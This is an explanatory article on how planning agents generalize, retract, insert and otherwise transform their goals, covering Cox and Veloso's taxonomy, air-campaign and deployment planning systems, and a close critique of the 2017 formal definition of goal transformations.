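# Goal Transformations: How Planning Agents Generalize, Replace, Postpone, Drop and Form Goals

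## What goals and plans are, and why a planner might change its goal

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out actions in advance. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the world, a set of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. An agent is a system that then carries out the actions, such as a robot, a game character or a piece of software. Plans often go wrong, and the usual remedy is to find another plan for the same goal.

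A smaller line of research studies agents that change the goal instead. An agent may aim for less than before or for something more general, postpone the goal, drop it, or take on a goal that nobody supplied. A goal transformation is a rule that takes the agent's current goal and returns a changed one. *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning* (Cox and Veloso, 1998) introduced the idea and a catalogue of such changes. Describing exactly what a goal transformation does requires an exact definition of a goal, and the standard one comes from classical planning.

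### States, operators and plans

A simple example has two blocks, A and B, on a table and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. A *predicate* is a property or relation with open places, such as on(x, y), which means "x rests on y". Filling the places with particular objects gives an *atom*, a statement that is either true or false. For example, on(A, B) means that block A rests on block B. A *state* is the set of all atoms true at one moment. Any atom missing from the set counts as false.

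An *operator* is a template for an *action*, and filling in its variables gives an action such as pickup(A). An operator's *preconditions* are the atoms that must be true before the agent can act, and its *effects* are the atoms that the action makes true or false. The operator pickup(x) has the preconditions ontable(x), clear(x) (nothing sits on x) and handempty. It makes holding(x) true and those three atoms false. The operator stack(x, y) requires holding(x) and clear(y). It makes on(x, y), clear(x) and handempty true, and holding(x) and clear(y) false. The operator putdown reverses pickup, and unstack reverses stack.

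A *plan* is a sequence of actions. The plan ⟨pickup(A), stack(A, B)⟩ takes the two-block world through three states:

| Moment | Atoms that are true |
|---|---|
| s₀, at the start | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| s₁, after pickup(A) | holding(A), ontable(B), clear(B) |
| s₂, after stack(A, B) | on(A, B), ontable(B), clear(A), handempty |

The order matters. In s₀ the hand is empty, so holding(A) is false and the agent cannot begin with stack(A, B).

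A *classical planning problem* is a triple, P = (Σ, s₀, g). Σ is the transition system, which consists of the set of possible states, the set of actions, and a function γ that maps a state and an action to the resulting state. For example, γ(s₀, pickup(A)) = s₁. The initial state is s₀, and the goal g consists of one or more atoms joined by "and". A plan π solves the problem if the agent can execute its actions in order from s₀ and the final state satisfies g. In symbols, this condition is γ(s₀, π) ⊨ g, where applying γ to a plan means applying it to each action in turn. For g = on(A, B), the plan in the table is a solution.

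A goal therefore divides states into those the agent will accept and those it will not. The two-block world has only five states (both blocks on the table, A on B, B on A, A in the hand, B in the hand). The goal on(A, B) holds in one of them. The goal ontable(B) holds in three, since B is on the table when both blocks are, when A sits on it, and when the hand holds A. Adding atoms to a goal can shrink the set of states in which it holds, but never enlarge it. The goal on(A, B) ∧ on(B, A) holds in no state, so no plan can achieve it. A goal with no atoms holds in every state, so the agent achieves it by doing nothing.

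### The fixed goal and the changing world

Classical planning is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, name three. First, the world is static, so nothing changes while the planner is working, and only the plan's own actions change anything during execution. Second, the world is determinate, meaning that the planner knows every relevant fact and every action has a definite outcome. Third, goals are all-or-nothing, so an agent left holding block A has achieved on(A, B) no more than one that never moved. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, adds that the classical world is finite, has a single actor and contains no explicit time.

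Few real environments fit this model. In *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) attribute its appeal to the relative ease of building and using it. Researchers have loosened its assumptions one at a time. Conditional planners prepare branches for facts they do not yet know, probabilistic planners allow actions with uncertain outcomes, and utility-based planners give credit for partial success. In 1998 Veloso and her co-authors judged that researchers had paid less attention to loosening the assumption of a static world than to loosening the others.

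Defining the problem as this triple also means assuming that the goal is a fixed input. Someone outside the planner supplies g before the search starts, and the search does not change it. A classical planner can return a plan or report that it has none, but it cannot return a different g.

That assumption is harder to maintain in *continuous planning*, which goes on while the world changes and the agent executes earlier steps. Some researchers prefer the name "continual planning" because the process stops and restarts instead of running without a break. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) describes an agent that interleaves planning with execution and replans when the situation changes or an action fails. *Towards a Framework for Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 1998) treats a plan as open-ended and having to evolve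 with its environment. Veloso and colleagues point out that the facts may also change before anyone acts, because planning a holiday or a large military operation can take hours or days.

A planner would naturally revise its plan, but Cox and Veloso claimed that in a changing world it often has to modify its goals too.

A military example shows why a planner might need to change its goal. Suppose a planner has the goal of securing a town centre and finds a correct plan, but the battle moves to an adjacent location before the troops carry it out. Every precondition in the plan may still be true, and the plan would still end with the town centre secure. It therefore passes the test γ(s₀, π) ⊨ g, but it is useless because the town centre was worth securing only while the fighting was there. Checking the plan against the goal will not reveal this problem, since the triple (Σ, s₀, g) does not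 include the reason for g.

The sensible response is to change the goal, but only as much as necessary, to securing the place where the battle now is. The change should be small because a planner that could change its goal freely could replace every hard goal with an easy one, or even with the goal that has no atoms.

### What sets off a change of goal

A goal may stop being worth pursuing, as in the town, or it may become unachievable. Three kinds of event commonly cause either change.

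One reason to change a goal is a resource shortfall. For example, an underwater survey vehicle might have ten sites to visit, but a strong current has drained its battery, leaving enough charge for at most seven sites by any route. All of the vehicle's actions still work, and it could reach any one of the ten sites if it went there alone, but it cannot make all ten atoms of its goal true together. It can drop the three least important sites, or keep the full goal and fail. Shortfalls can also add goals. A survey in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of workshop papers, describes MADBot, a system for a simulated planetary rover. MADBot creates a new goal of recharging when the battery falls below 50%.

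A planner may also change its goal because of a failure, either during execution or before it. Aha and colleagues include a demonstration by Robert Bobrow and others in which a simulated car begins a turn on a patch of ice, and turning the wheel does not turn the car. In the first version, the driving agent keeps its goal of following the route, applies its normal correction of turning the wheel further, and crashes into the building on the far corner. In the second, the agent notices that its actions are not having the effects it predicted. It suspends the goal of following the route and gives priority to a background goal of avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction the car is already moving and brakes, misses the turn, stops safely beyond the ice, and then plans a new route to its original destination. This single scenario does not measure how often such a switch would help, but it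 shows why trying harder at the same goal can be the wrong response to a failed action.

The other sort of failure is a search that ends without a plan. For on(A, B) ∧ on(B, A), the planner can examine all five states and prove that no plan exists. Larger problems seldom allow such an exhaustive search, so the planner may run out of time before it finds a plan or proves that there is none. An agent that changes its goal at that point may be giving up a goal it could have achieved.

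The last reason a planner might change its goal is new information. Veloso and colleagues give the example of a truck that must carry all the packages now in Pittsburgh. While the planner is still working, another package arrives at the depot. The goal is still worded as "all the packages", but the list of atoms it stands for has grown by one, so the planner must add the goal of loading the new package. New information can also change the plan without changing the goal. In a related example, the plan includes landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh, but fog closes in. The planner must then replace the landing with some other action, while its goal stays the same.

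An agent cannot watch every fact in the world for news of this kind. Veloso, Pollack and Cox propose that the planner record the reasons for its choices and monitor only the facts on which those reasons rest. These include facts that counted against plans it rejected. If Washington was the preferred landing site but had bad weather, the planner monitors the weather there. However, the monitors cover the reasons for choosing one action over another, not the reason for having the top-level goal. In the town-centre example, the battle could therefore move without triggering any monitor, provided that the move changed none of the facts on which the plan depended.

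These triggers overlap in practice, since news of fog is also advance notice that an action will fail. A trigger also doesn't determine the response. In their survey, Aha and colleagues contrast systems that respond to trouble by repairing or replacing the plan for the original goal with systems that reconsider the goal. Choosing between these responses is itself a problem.

### Goals as things to reason about

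The second approach is called *goal reasoning*. Aha and colleagues define it as an agent's ability to reason about, formulate, select and manage its goals. They argue that nobody can specify in advance which goal an agent should pursue in every conceivable state of a complex environment, so the agent must make some of these choices itself. One branch, goal-driven autonomy, focuses on agents that form new goals when events contradict their expectations.

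Goal reasoning is a small field. In 2013 Aha wrote in the preface to the collection that no mature application yet existed, and the topic is still marginal in mainstream planning. The 24-chapter textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) begins with the deterministic model and covers goal reasoning in about a page, in the last section of the last chapter.

The idea is older than the name. Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, complained that high-level goals were "generally handed to the planner" and that most systems did not address where those goals came from. He held that an autonomous planner needs to infer its own goals, for instance by recognizing that its power supply is low and that it should do something about it. His design, which he was then building into a program called PANDORA, included a goal detector that monitored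 the outside world, the planner's internal states, and the hypothetical futures in which the planner tried out its plans.

Wilensky's larger contribution was to treat difficulties in planning as goals too. When two goals conflict, his planner acquires a *meta-goal*, a goal about its other goals, to resolve the conflict, and pursues it with the same machinery it uses for everything else. The meta-goals are based on a few general principles, one of which is to avoid impossible goals.

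In his running example, a man called John wants to fetch his newspaper and stay dry, but finds that it is raining. John can look for a plan that serves both goals, such as wearing a raincoat or sending the dog. If he finds none, the planner compares the outcomes it could still achieve. John might go without the paper, or fetch it and get soaked. He might also run, which would get him the paper and keep him partly dry. "Stay dry" has then become "stay as dry as possible", a change that classical planning cannot represent because its goals are all-or-nothing.

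In another version, John gives up on the newspaper and turns on the radio. Wilensky explains that fetching the paper was only a means of finding out the news. John has dropped the goal of getting the paper, but he is still pursuing the goal of finding out the news with a different plan. Whether something counts as a change of goal thus depends on how much of the agent's purpose the planner represents. Similarly, in the town centre example, a planner that also had the goal of winning the battle could treat the move to the new location as ordinary replanning. A planner whose only goal is "secure the town centre" has to change that goal because it has no higher goal to replan for.

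## The first catalogue of goal changes, from air-campaign planning

Military staffs plan an air campaign in layers, and each layer sets goals for the one below. A change that the commander sees as ordinary replanning can therefore be a change of goal for the people choosing targets. The 1998 catalogue of goal changes comes from this kind of planning. The planning software behind it had earlier been used for a related military problem, moving forces to where a mission needs them.

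### From objectives to targets

In 1996 the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI) at the University of Edinburgh charted the steps of planning an air campaign. In AIAI's *Plan Air Campaign*, planners identify and rank the air objectives, review the enemy's course of action and divide up the planning problem. They also produce an ordered set of tasks and a ranked list of targets. An objective is a broad effect, such as control of the air. A task is a more specific contribution to that effect, and a target is a specific thing to attack.

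For example, suppose the objective is to keep enemy tanks from crossing a river. The task might be to close the crossings, and the targets might be four bridges. The target list as a classical goal is destroyed(b₁) ∧ destroyed(b₂) ∧ destroyed(b₃) ∧ destroyed(b₄).

Breaking the objective down into the four atoms takes judgement, because different sets of tasks can serve the same objective. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* describes a program for this step, the Strategy Development Assistant. The user picks an objective, and the program proposes one or more ways to break it down, drawn from a library of templates based on an expert's theory of air campaigns. It also uses databases about the current situation to help the user adapt the template. The designers meant it as an aid, and users could plan without it.

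The goals that the breakdown produces depend on facts about the situation. Destroying four bridges closes the river only if the river has no other crossings. If a reconnaissance flight finds a fifth crossing, a floating bridge built overnight, the planner can still achieve all four atoms, but the tanks will get across. If a flood has carried away the second bridge, one atom is already true and the aircraft assigned to it are free for other work. The tanks may also have moved to another river, just as the battle moved away from the town centre.

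A shortage of aircraft has the same effect as the survey vehicle's drained battery. Suppose that two aircraft can destroy a bridge, one can only damage it, and each aircraft can fly only once. The full goal of destroying four bridges then needs eight aircraft. If only seven can fly, they can destroy any three bridges but not all four.

A ranked target list helps a planner choose which bridge to give up, but the ranking alone is not enough. Destroying three of the four bridges may delay the tanks for days, or the tanks may just cross the fourth. The value of each attack depends on the other attacks and on the objective they serve, so a planner that knows only the target list cannot tell how much a partial success is worth.

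It also matters who may change the goal. *Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process* (Kingston and Lydiard, 1996) models rights and responsibilities alongside the process and its assets. An officer who chooses targets may be the first to notice that the tanks have gone elsewhere, but may have no authority to change the objective. Software that rewrites goals needs a similar limit on which layers it may change.

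Much of the work on air-campaign planning at the time focused on keeping plans workable. For example, *CPEF* (Myers, 1999) described a system that generated, executed and repaired plans for air superiority in a simulated operation.

### Deployment plans and the reasons behind them

Force deployment is planned separately from an air campaign. A deployment planner decides which units and supplies a mission needs, where they should go, when, and by what transport. The result is a large data file, the Time Phased Force Deployment Data. According to *Joint Assistant for Development and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001), an entry can start out as generic as "fighter aircraft". As the plan matures, planners replace it with an actual unit, then check whether the supplies and transport are sufficient. A finished plan may be stored for years, and planners generally have to modify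 it when they need it in a crisis.

Planners therefore have good reason to work from old plans. The Force Management and Analysis Tool (ForMAT), which the MITRE Corporation created and BBN Technologies later developed, lets them browse and edit earlier deployment plans. Its basic unit is the force module, a group of combat and supporting forces that can meet a mission requirement. A user can copy a module from an old plan, move units between modules, or link several small modules into a force for a large operation.

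ForMAT users find old modules through descriptive labels, each with an attribute and a value. An exact query returns only the modules whose labels match the request. Some values belong to hierarchies, which a generalized query uses to also return modules that match at a more general level. For example, a planner who finds no precedent for flood relief in Honduras might find one for disaster relief in Central America.

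A generalized query moves up a hierarchy, much as some of the goal changes in the 1998 catalogue do, but it relaxes only the search for a precedent. The mission is still flood relief in Honduras, so the planner has to adapt the old module to it.

Prodigy/Analogy, from Carnegie Mellon University, generates plans itself, whereas ForMAT helps people plan. It adds a memory of past plans to Prodigy, a classical planner that searches for a sequence of actions. Prodigy/Analogy stores each plan with the reasons for its choices, and uses those reasons to adapt the plan to a new problem. In the two-block world, for instance, the plan ⟨pickup(A), stack(A, B)⟩ includes pickup(A) because stack(A, B) requires holding(A). If the robot hand already holds A in the new problem, that reason no longer applies, so the planner can leave out pickup(A).

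In the mid-1990s researchers joined the two programs into a *mixed-initiative* system, in which a person and a program build a plan together. The programs exchanged messages while the user worked. Prodigy/Analogy needed the reasons behind a plan to adapt it, so the designers had users state their objectives and link them. The system could store and reuse this rationale, and the planner could then suggest similar past plans and plausible changes to them.

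JADE, a later system, added PARKA, a knowledge base from the University of Maryland. When a user copied a force module into a new plan, JADE gave a reminder to change the module's locations. Mulvehill and colleagues report that a military planner could use JADE to build a preliminary deployment plan in less than an hour. This is the developers' own figure, and it measures drafting speed, not whether a planner should change its goals.

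### Goals the planner did not expect

In 1997, the researchers integrating the planner Prodigy with ForMAT described several ways in which users' goals differed from the classical form.

Users asked for actions as well as states. In an example from Mulvehill and her co-authors, the mission guidance includes "provide search and rescue", which is an activity rather than a state of the world. A planner can try to translate such a request into the state that the action would bring about, so that "pick up block A" becomes holding(A). But if the hand already holds A, that goal is already achieved and the planner will do nothing, which will puzzle a user who wanted to see the arm move.

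Users also stated goals at different levels of generality. A user might ask for fighter aircraft at an airfield without minding which squadron came, but the planner's operators apply only to particular squadrons, so the planner must choose one. It is more awkward when a user names one squadron although any would do, because the goal then becomes impossible if that squadron is unavailable.

Lastly, users mixed their final goals with subgoals, which matter only as steps toward them. Suppose a user of the two-block world asks for on(A, B) and holding(A), thinking of the two stages of the job. The plan ⟨pickup(A), stack(A, B)⟩ achieves holding(A) and then on(A, B). But no single state contains both atoms, because stacking the block means letting go of it. A planner that requires both in the final state will report that the problem has no solution, even though this plan does what the user wants.

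The researchers reported that Prodigy could handle these kinds of goals once they had integrated it with ForMAT. The difficulty throughout this work was finding out what the user meant. The catalogue published a year later dealt with goals that the planner had interpreted correctly but that became unsuitable when the world changed.

### The 1998 catalogue

Cox and Veloso wanted a planner that would choose a suitable goal change by itself when the world changed, and then solve the new problem completely. They called their list of goal changes a taxonomy.

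Some operations work on the parts of a goal, and others work on the set of goals that the planner must achieve. An atom has a predicate and arguments, and either may belong to an *abstraction hierarchy*, an ordering from general to specific. An argument may also be a value on an ordered scale, such as a percentage. Later restatements of the catalogue list ten operations, including one that changes nothing. The table applies them to the imaginary river campaign.

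| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Replaces the predicate with a more general one | "Destroy the fourth bridge" becomes "damage the fourth bridge" |
| Specialization | Replaces the predicate with a more specific one | "Damage the fourth bridge" becomes "destroy the fourth bridge" |
| Abstraction | Replaces an argument with a more general type | "An F-15 squadron at the airfield" becomes "a fighter squadron at the airfield" |
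| Concretion | Replaces an argument with a more specific type | "A fighter squadron at the airfield" becomes "an F-15 squadron at the airfield" |
| Erosion | Lowers the value that the goal asks for | "Cut river traffic by 100%" becomes "cut it by 50%" |
| Escalation | Raises the value that the goal asks for | "Cut river traffic by 50%" becomes "cut it by 100%" |
| Substitution | Replaces the goal with an equivalent one | "No bridge is open" becomes "every bridge is closed" |
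| Retraction | Removes a goal from the set to achieve now | The planner drops the fourth bridge |
| Insertion | Adds a goal to the set | The planner adds the newly found floating bridge |
| Identity | Leaves the goal as it is | The planner keeps all four bridges because an eighth aircraft is now ready |

In the restatements, a goal can also move along a part-whole hierarchy, so a goal about a bridge might become a goal about one of its spans.

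Most of the operations come in opposite pairs. A planner that lowered its goal when an aircraft broke down can raise it again after the repair, so the catalogue covers gains in resources as well as losses.

The catalogue does not list deferral, which means keeping a goal but postponing work on it, or abandonment, which means giving it up for good. Both names come from wider or later usage. Retraction covers only the removal of a goal from the planner's current set, whether or not the agent means to come back to it. Insertion is the catalogue's name for what other researchers call goal formulation. Later researchers use the broader category of *goal operations*, which covers changes to a goal as well as selecting it, monitoring it and delegating it to another agent.

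The categories are broad enough to include things that classical planners already do. For example, a planner that adopts holding(A) as a subgoal so that it can stack block A is performing a kind of insertion. Operations that change what the user asked for are more unusual, because a classical planner adds subgoals only to achieve the original goal.

Which name fits also depends on how the engineer described the world. Settling for a damaged bridge instead of a destroyed one is generalization if "destroyed" and "damaged" are predicates in a hierarchy, but erosion if the engineer recorded damage as a percentage, even though the tanks' chance of crossing is the same in both cases.

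Cox and Veloso built several of the transformations into Prodigy, designing the set particularly for changes in resources. In their abstract they report that experiments showed the approach was effective, but they do not identify the transformations or give any figures. The abstract is therefore evidence that a planner can make such changes automatically, but not of how much they help.

How much goal changes help would depend heavily on what the experimenter compared them with. In the campaign with seven aircraft, a planner with the fixed goal of destroying all four bridges finds no plan and attacks nothing. A planner that can retract one goal does much better than that, but no better than a planner with the unchanging instruction "destroy as many bridges as possible". Both would destroy three bridges and leave one aircraft idle.

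Generalization would let the planner destroy three bridges and send the last aircraft to damage the fourth. Whether that last flight is worth the fuel depends on whether a damaged bridge can carry a tank. With only four aircraft, the planner could destroy two bridges or damage all four. If damage stops tanks, damaging all four closes every crossing, while destroying two leaves the other two open. If damage only slows tanks, destroying two may be better. An experimenter therefore needs to score the changed goals as well as the original ones, and the result will depend partly on the value given to a damaged bridge.

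*A Distributed Planning Approach Using Multiagent Goal Transformations* (2003) extends goal transformations to groups of cooperating planning agents with different capabilities. These agents change their goals when they lack either resources or abilities. For instance, an agent might have plenty of fuel but no way to cross water. In this preliminary work, the agents use goal changes to coordinate.

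### Letting people move the goals

If the right goal change depends on what a damaged bridge is worth, it may make sense to let a person choose the change. Cox and Chen Zhang pursued this idea in a mixed-initiative system called GTrans. *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2005) compared two ways of presenting a planning problem to a user, one based on search and the other on changing goals.

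Planners usually model planning as search. To achieve on(A, B), a planner working backward finds that stack(A, B) would produce it but requires holding(A), so it looks for an action that produces holding(A). A planner working forward applies actions to the current state and checks what becomes true. A user who plans this way has to think about operators, preconditions and effects.

In the other model, users work with a visual representation of the domain. They set up goals and assign resources to them. As conditions change, they shift the goals along dimensions such as generality to balance the goals with the available resources. In the river campaign, a user would see that the goals need eight aircraft and only seven are available, lower the fourth bridge's goal from "destroyed" to "damaged", and assign the remaining aircraft to it. The program may still search for the actions, but the user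 does not need to know how it does this.

Cox and Zhang tested people's performance under both models and found that many did better when they planned by moving goals. *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2007) reports the same finding in nearly the same words, so the two publications are weak evidence that the result has been replicated. The abstracts do not give the number of participants, the tasks or the size of the difference. They report an improvement only for "many" people, so a good number of others may have done the same or worse.

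The finding has several possible explanations. Moving goals may be a more natural way for people to think about a plan. A good visual display may also help, regardless of the idea behind it. Or the advantage may come from being allowed to settle for less, since a user looking for a plan to destroy four bridges with seven aircraft will not find one.

Varying the supply of aircraft would help separate these explanations. With eight aircraft the original goal is achievable, so permission to lower it should make little difference. If people still did better by moving goals, the display or the way of thinking would be the more likely cause. If the advantage appeared only with seven aircraft or fewer, it would probably come from being able to change the goal, and its size would again depend on how the experimenter scored a damaged bridge.

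## A formal definition of a goal transformation

A program that changes its own goals needs an exact rule for which goals it may change, under what conditions, and into what. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) gives such a rule in the notation of classical planning. A goal transformation, written δ, turns one goal into another, much as an action turns one state into another.

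A small constructed example, in which a van has to supply three clinics, makes the definitions easier to test. Each clinic receives nothing, a warm delivery or a cold one, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. The atom delivered(3) means that clinic 3 has received something, and cold(3) means that it has received a cold delivery. A cold delivery to clinic 3 makes both atoms true. The van has plenty of ordinary boxes but only two cold boxes, so it can reach every state except the one in which all three clinics have a cold delivery.

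The van's original goal is cold(1) ∧ cold(2) ∧ cold(3), which holds only in that unreachable state. Each of the other goals in the table holds in more states, including some that the van can reach.

| Goal | States that satisfy it | Of these, within reach |
|---|---|---|
| All three clinics cold | 1 | 0 |
| Clinics 1 and 2 cold, clinic 3 delivered | 2 | 1 |
| Clinics 1 and 2 cold, nothing asked for clinic 3 | 3 | 2 |
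| All three clinics delivered | 8 | 7 |

### The four parts of a transformation

A goal transformation has four parts, much like those of a planning operator: δ = (head(δ), parameter(δ), pre(δ), res(δ)). The head is its name and the parameter is the goal it takes as input. The preconditions are the conditions under which it applies, and the result is the goal it returns. A transformation that weakens the third clinic's goal would look like this:

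| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Head | weaken-3 |
| Parameter | a goal that includes cold(3) |
| Preconditions | the goal asks for more cold deliveries than there are cold boxes |
| Result | the same goal with delivered(3) in place of cold(3) |

The tuples Cox and his co-authors wrote for generalization and specialization also have this form, with a precondition about whether resources are scarce or plentiful.

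If G is the set of possible goals, a transformation δ is a function from G to G. The paper defines Δ, the set of transformations available to the agent, as {δ | δ: G → G}. Taken literally, Δ contains every such function. In the clinic example, a goal can require a cold delivery, any delivery or nothing at each of the three clinics, so there are 27 goals and 27²⁷ functions, or about 4 × 10³⁸. One of these functions turns every goal into the empty goal, which has no atoms. In practice, an engineer has to write Δ as a short list, and the definition does not restrict what goes on it.

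Δ contains the identity transformation. Its only precondition is "true", so it always applies. Cox and colleagues include it to represent a decision to keep the current goal.

A transformation of type G → G receives only a goal, so it has no access to facts about the world, such as the number of cold boxes. The paper uses a separate procedure to check the preconditions against the current state. The state can therefore determine whether a transformation applies, but not what goal it returns. This is enough for weaken-3, whose result is the same however many boxes are missing, but not for the town-centre example, where the new goal depends on where the battle has gone. The engineer would need a separate transformation for each possible location, with the precondition that the battle is there.

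### How the agent picks and applies transformations

The function β combines the state and the goal. It takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal, which may be the same one. In symbols, β: S × G → G. It also updates the goal agenda, the set of all goals the agent holds. To find out which transformations to apply, β calls a second function, "choose", which goes through Δ as follows:

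1. If Δ is empty, return an empty sequence.
2. Otherwise, look at the first transformation in Δ. If all its preconditions hold, put it in the sequence and run "choose" on the rest of Δ.
3. If any precondition fails, leave it out and run "choose" on the rest of Δ.

With this sequence, β does the following:

1. Reverse the sequence.
2. If it contains only insertion, add the new goal to the agenda. Return the current goal and the new goal joined by "and".
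3. If it contains insertion along with other transformations, set insertion aside and apply the others to the current goal one after another. Put the result in the current goal's place on the agenda, add the new goal to the agenda, and return the two joined by "and".
4. If it does not contain insertion, apply all the transformations one after another. Put the result in the current goal's place on the agenda and return it.

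For example, suppose that Δ contains only weaken-3 and the identity transformation. The van has two cold boxes and the goal requires three cold deliveries, so "choose" picks both transformations. β then takes step 4. The identity transformation has no effect, and weaken-3 changes cold(3) to delivered(3). Two states satisfy the new goal, and the van can reach one of them.

"Choose" picks the identity transformation every time, because its precondition is always true, so picking it does not mean deciding to keep the goal. The goal stays the same only if "choose" picks no transformation that changes it. Because the sequence always includes identity, it never contains insertion alone, so β never takes step 2. This does no harm, because step 3 gives the same result.

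The reversal in step 1 is a more practical problem. The paper explains that "choose" inverts the order of Δ and that reversing the sequence restores it. But in the paper's notation for plans, a vertical bar puts one item in front of a list. If the bar means the same thing in "choose", the sequence is already in the right order and step 1 reverses it. The intention is clear enough, but a programmer who copied the definition exactly would apply the last transformation first.

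### When several transformations apply

Now suppose that Δ has a weakening transformation for each clinic: weaken-1, weaken-2 and weaken-3. Each has the precondition that the goal requires more cold deliveries than there are cold boxes. The goal requires three and there are two boxes, so "choose" selects all three transformations. β applies them all, and the goal becomes "all three clinics delivered". Eight states satisfy this goal, including one in which every clinic gets a warm delivery and both cold boxes stay in the van.

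Weakening one clinic's goal would have been enough, but the function "choose" keeps everything in Δ that applies. It doesn't rank the options or stop once the goal becomes achievable. This conflicts with the paper's advice to change a goal as little as possible. In the paper's worked example, an agent short of mortar weakens only as many parts of its goal as the shortage requires, but nothing in the definition of "choose" explains why it stops there.

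The excess arises because "choose" builds the whole sequence before β applies any of it, so it checks every transformation's precondition against the original goal. If β checked each transformation just before applying it, weaken-1 would reduce the number of cold deliveries to two. The precondition of weaken-2 and weaken-3 would then fail, and the new goal would accept two states instead of eight. However, clinic 1 would get the warm delivery only because its transformation came first in Δ, so the order of Δ would rank the clinics whether or not the engineer intended it to.

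Checking early can also leave a transformation with nothing to change. Suppose Δ contains drop-3, which removes cold(3) from the goal, followed by weaken-3. Both apply to the original goal, but once drop-3 has removed cold(3), weaken-3 has no atom to weaken, and the definition does not cover this case. In the opposite order, weaken-3 changes cold(3) to delivered(3), which leaves no cold(3) for drop-3 to remove. Defining drop-3 to remove any requirement about clinic 3 would make the second order work, but not the first.

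A transformation may also become applicable only after an earlier one has changed the goal. An agent might first weaken "cold delivery" to "delivery" and then, if the road is blocked, to "a telephone call to the clinic". The second change does not apply to the original goal, so "choose" leaves it out. "Choose" also considers each transformation only once. The agent has to run β again to make the second change, which is not a serious limitation if it runs β often.

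Cox and his co-authors acknowledge part of the problem, leaving to future work a fuller selection algorithm and the question of whether to change the plan or the goal. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni, Cox and colleagues, 2021) proposed a first method for choosing between goal operations when several are possible at once. *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) extended the choice to three operations: forming a new goal, changing a goal, and selecting another goal from the agenda.

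In the 2022 procedure, the agent applies rules in a fixed order to pick one operation for responding to an unexpected event. If the event could do serious harm and the agent has enough resources, it forms a new goal to address the event. If the harm is low, resources are sufficient, and both changing and selecting a goal are possible, the agent compares the goals that would result. It prefers goals that respond to a crisis, then goals that preserve the agent or its resources, then ordinary tasks. If the two goals are the same type, it picks the operation that uses fewer resources. In simulations, an agent that followed these rules achieved more of its goals than one that picked operations at random.

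The rules do not settle the clinic example. The agent counts its resources as sufficient only if it expects to achieve more than 85% of its goals. With two cold boxes for three clinics, and each clinic counted as one goal, it can expect to achieve only 67%, so none of the three rules applies. As an example of how to extend the procedure, the paper adds a rule that an agent without enough resources delegates the goal to another agent, but this does not help if there is no second van. Even when the rules select goal change, they do not determine whether to weaken a clinic's goal or drop it, or which clinic should lose its cold delivery.

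### Operations that are hard to fit into the definition

Retraction fits the type G → G as long as something remains of the goal. Dropping clinic 3 from the van's goal leaves cold(1) ∧ cold(2), which is still a goal. But if the van's only goal is cold(3), the function must still return a member of G, and the only candidate is the empty goal. β then replaces cold(3) on the agenda with the empty goal. β has a step that adds a goal to the agenda but no step that removes one.

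Insertion has the opposite difficulty, because it has a result but no input. The 2017 paper writes it as δ*() = g, which is not a function from G to G. *The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) rewrites it as δ*(∅) → g, which makes the empty goal its input. This fixes the notation, but the goal that should be inserted also depends on what has happened in the world. An agent that has just noticed a fire should form a different goal from one that has just noticed a flat battery, yet the input is the empty goal in both cases.

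The two papers also differ on what happens to the new goal. In the 2017 version, β immediately joins it to the current goal, which can make an achievable goal impossible. If the van is using its two cold boxes to supply clinics 1 and 2, inserting cold(3) gives it a goal that no plan can satisfy. In the 2020 paper's worked example, β returns only the new goal, and the agent decides in a later step which goals on its agenda to pursue. Such an agent could leave cold(3) on the agenda until another box is available.

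Cox and colleagues claim more broadly that every goal operation is a kind of transformation, but they formalize only forming and changing goals. Selecting a goal is a good test of the claim. Suppose the van's agenda contains the clinic goal and the goal of refuelling, and the agent decides to refuel first. As a function from G to G, this decision turns the clinic goal into the refuelling goal. β would then overwrite the clinic goal on the agenda, and the agent would forget about the clinics. To represent selection properly, a transformation would have to take and return both the current goal and the whole agenda.

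### Replanning after a goal change

A changed goal usually needs a changed plan. The formalism has a third function for this, φ, which takes a state, a goal and an existing plan and returns a plan. Cox shows that the same function covers ordinary planning, where the existing plan is empty, as well as replanning:

| Situation | What the agent computes |
|---|---|
| Someone supplies a goal and there is no plan yet | φ(s₀, g, ∅) |
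| The agent forms its own goal and there is no plan yet | φ(s₀, β(s₀, ∅), ∅) |
| The world changes and the agent keeps its goal | φ(s, g, π) |
| The world changes and the agent reconsiders its goal | φ(s, β(s, g), π) |

Because φ receives the old plan, it can reuse the parts that still work. Suppose the van sets out with three cold boxes and a plan to visit the clinics in order, and one of the remaining boxes breaks after the first delivery. If β then weakens the goal for clinic 3, φ can keep the delivery to clinic 2 and replace only the last step with a delivery in an ordinary box.

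In Cox's example, a simulated underwater vehicle has a seven-step plan to clear mines from two areas. During the second step, on the way to the first area, its sonar detects an unexpected mine outside the shipping lane. The agent adds the goal of avoiding the mine. φ keeps the five remaining steps and puts two new ones before them, one to avoid the mine and one to continue to the first area.

The 2017 paper combines γ, β and φ into one recursive equation. The agent forms a goal, makes a plan and carries out the first action. After each action, it looks at the new state, runs β on its goal and φ on the rest of the plan, and then takes the next action. β usually returns the same goal.

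A plan in this loop succeeds if its final state satisfies the goal the agent holds at the end, whereas classical planning requires the final state to satisfy the goal the planner received. If the van weakened all three delivery goals and then made the deliveries warm, it would pass this test just as well as if it had delivered all three cold.

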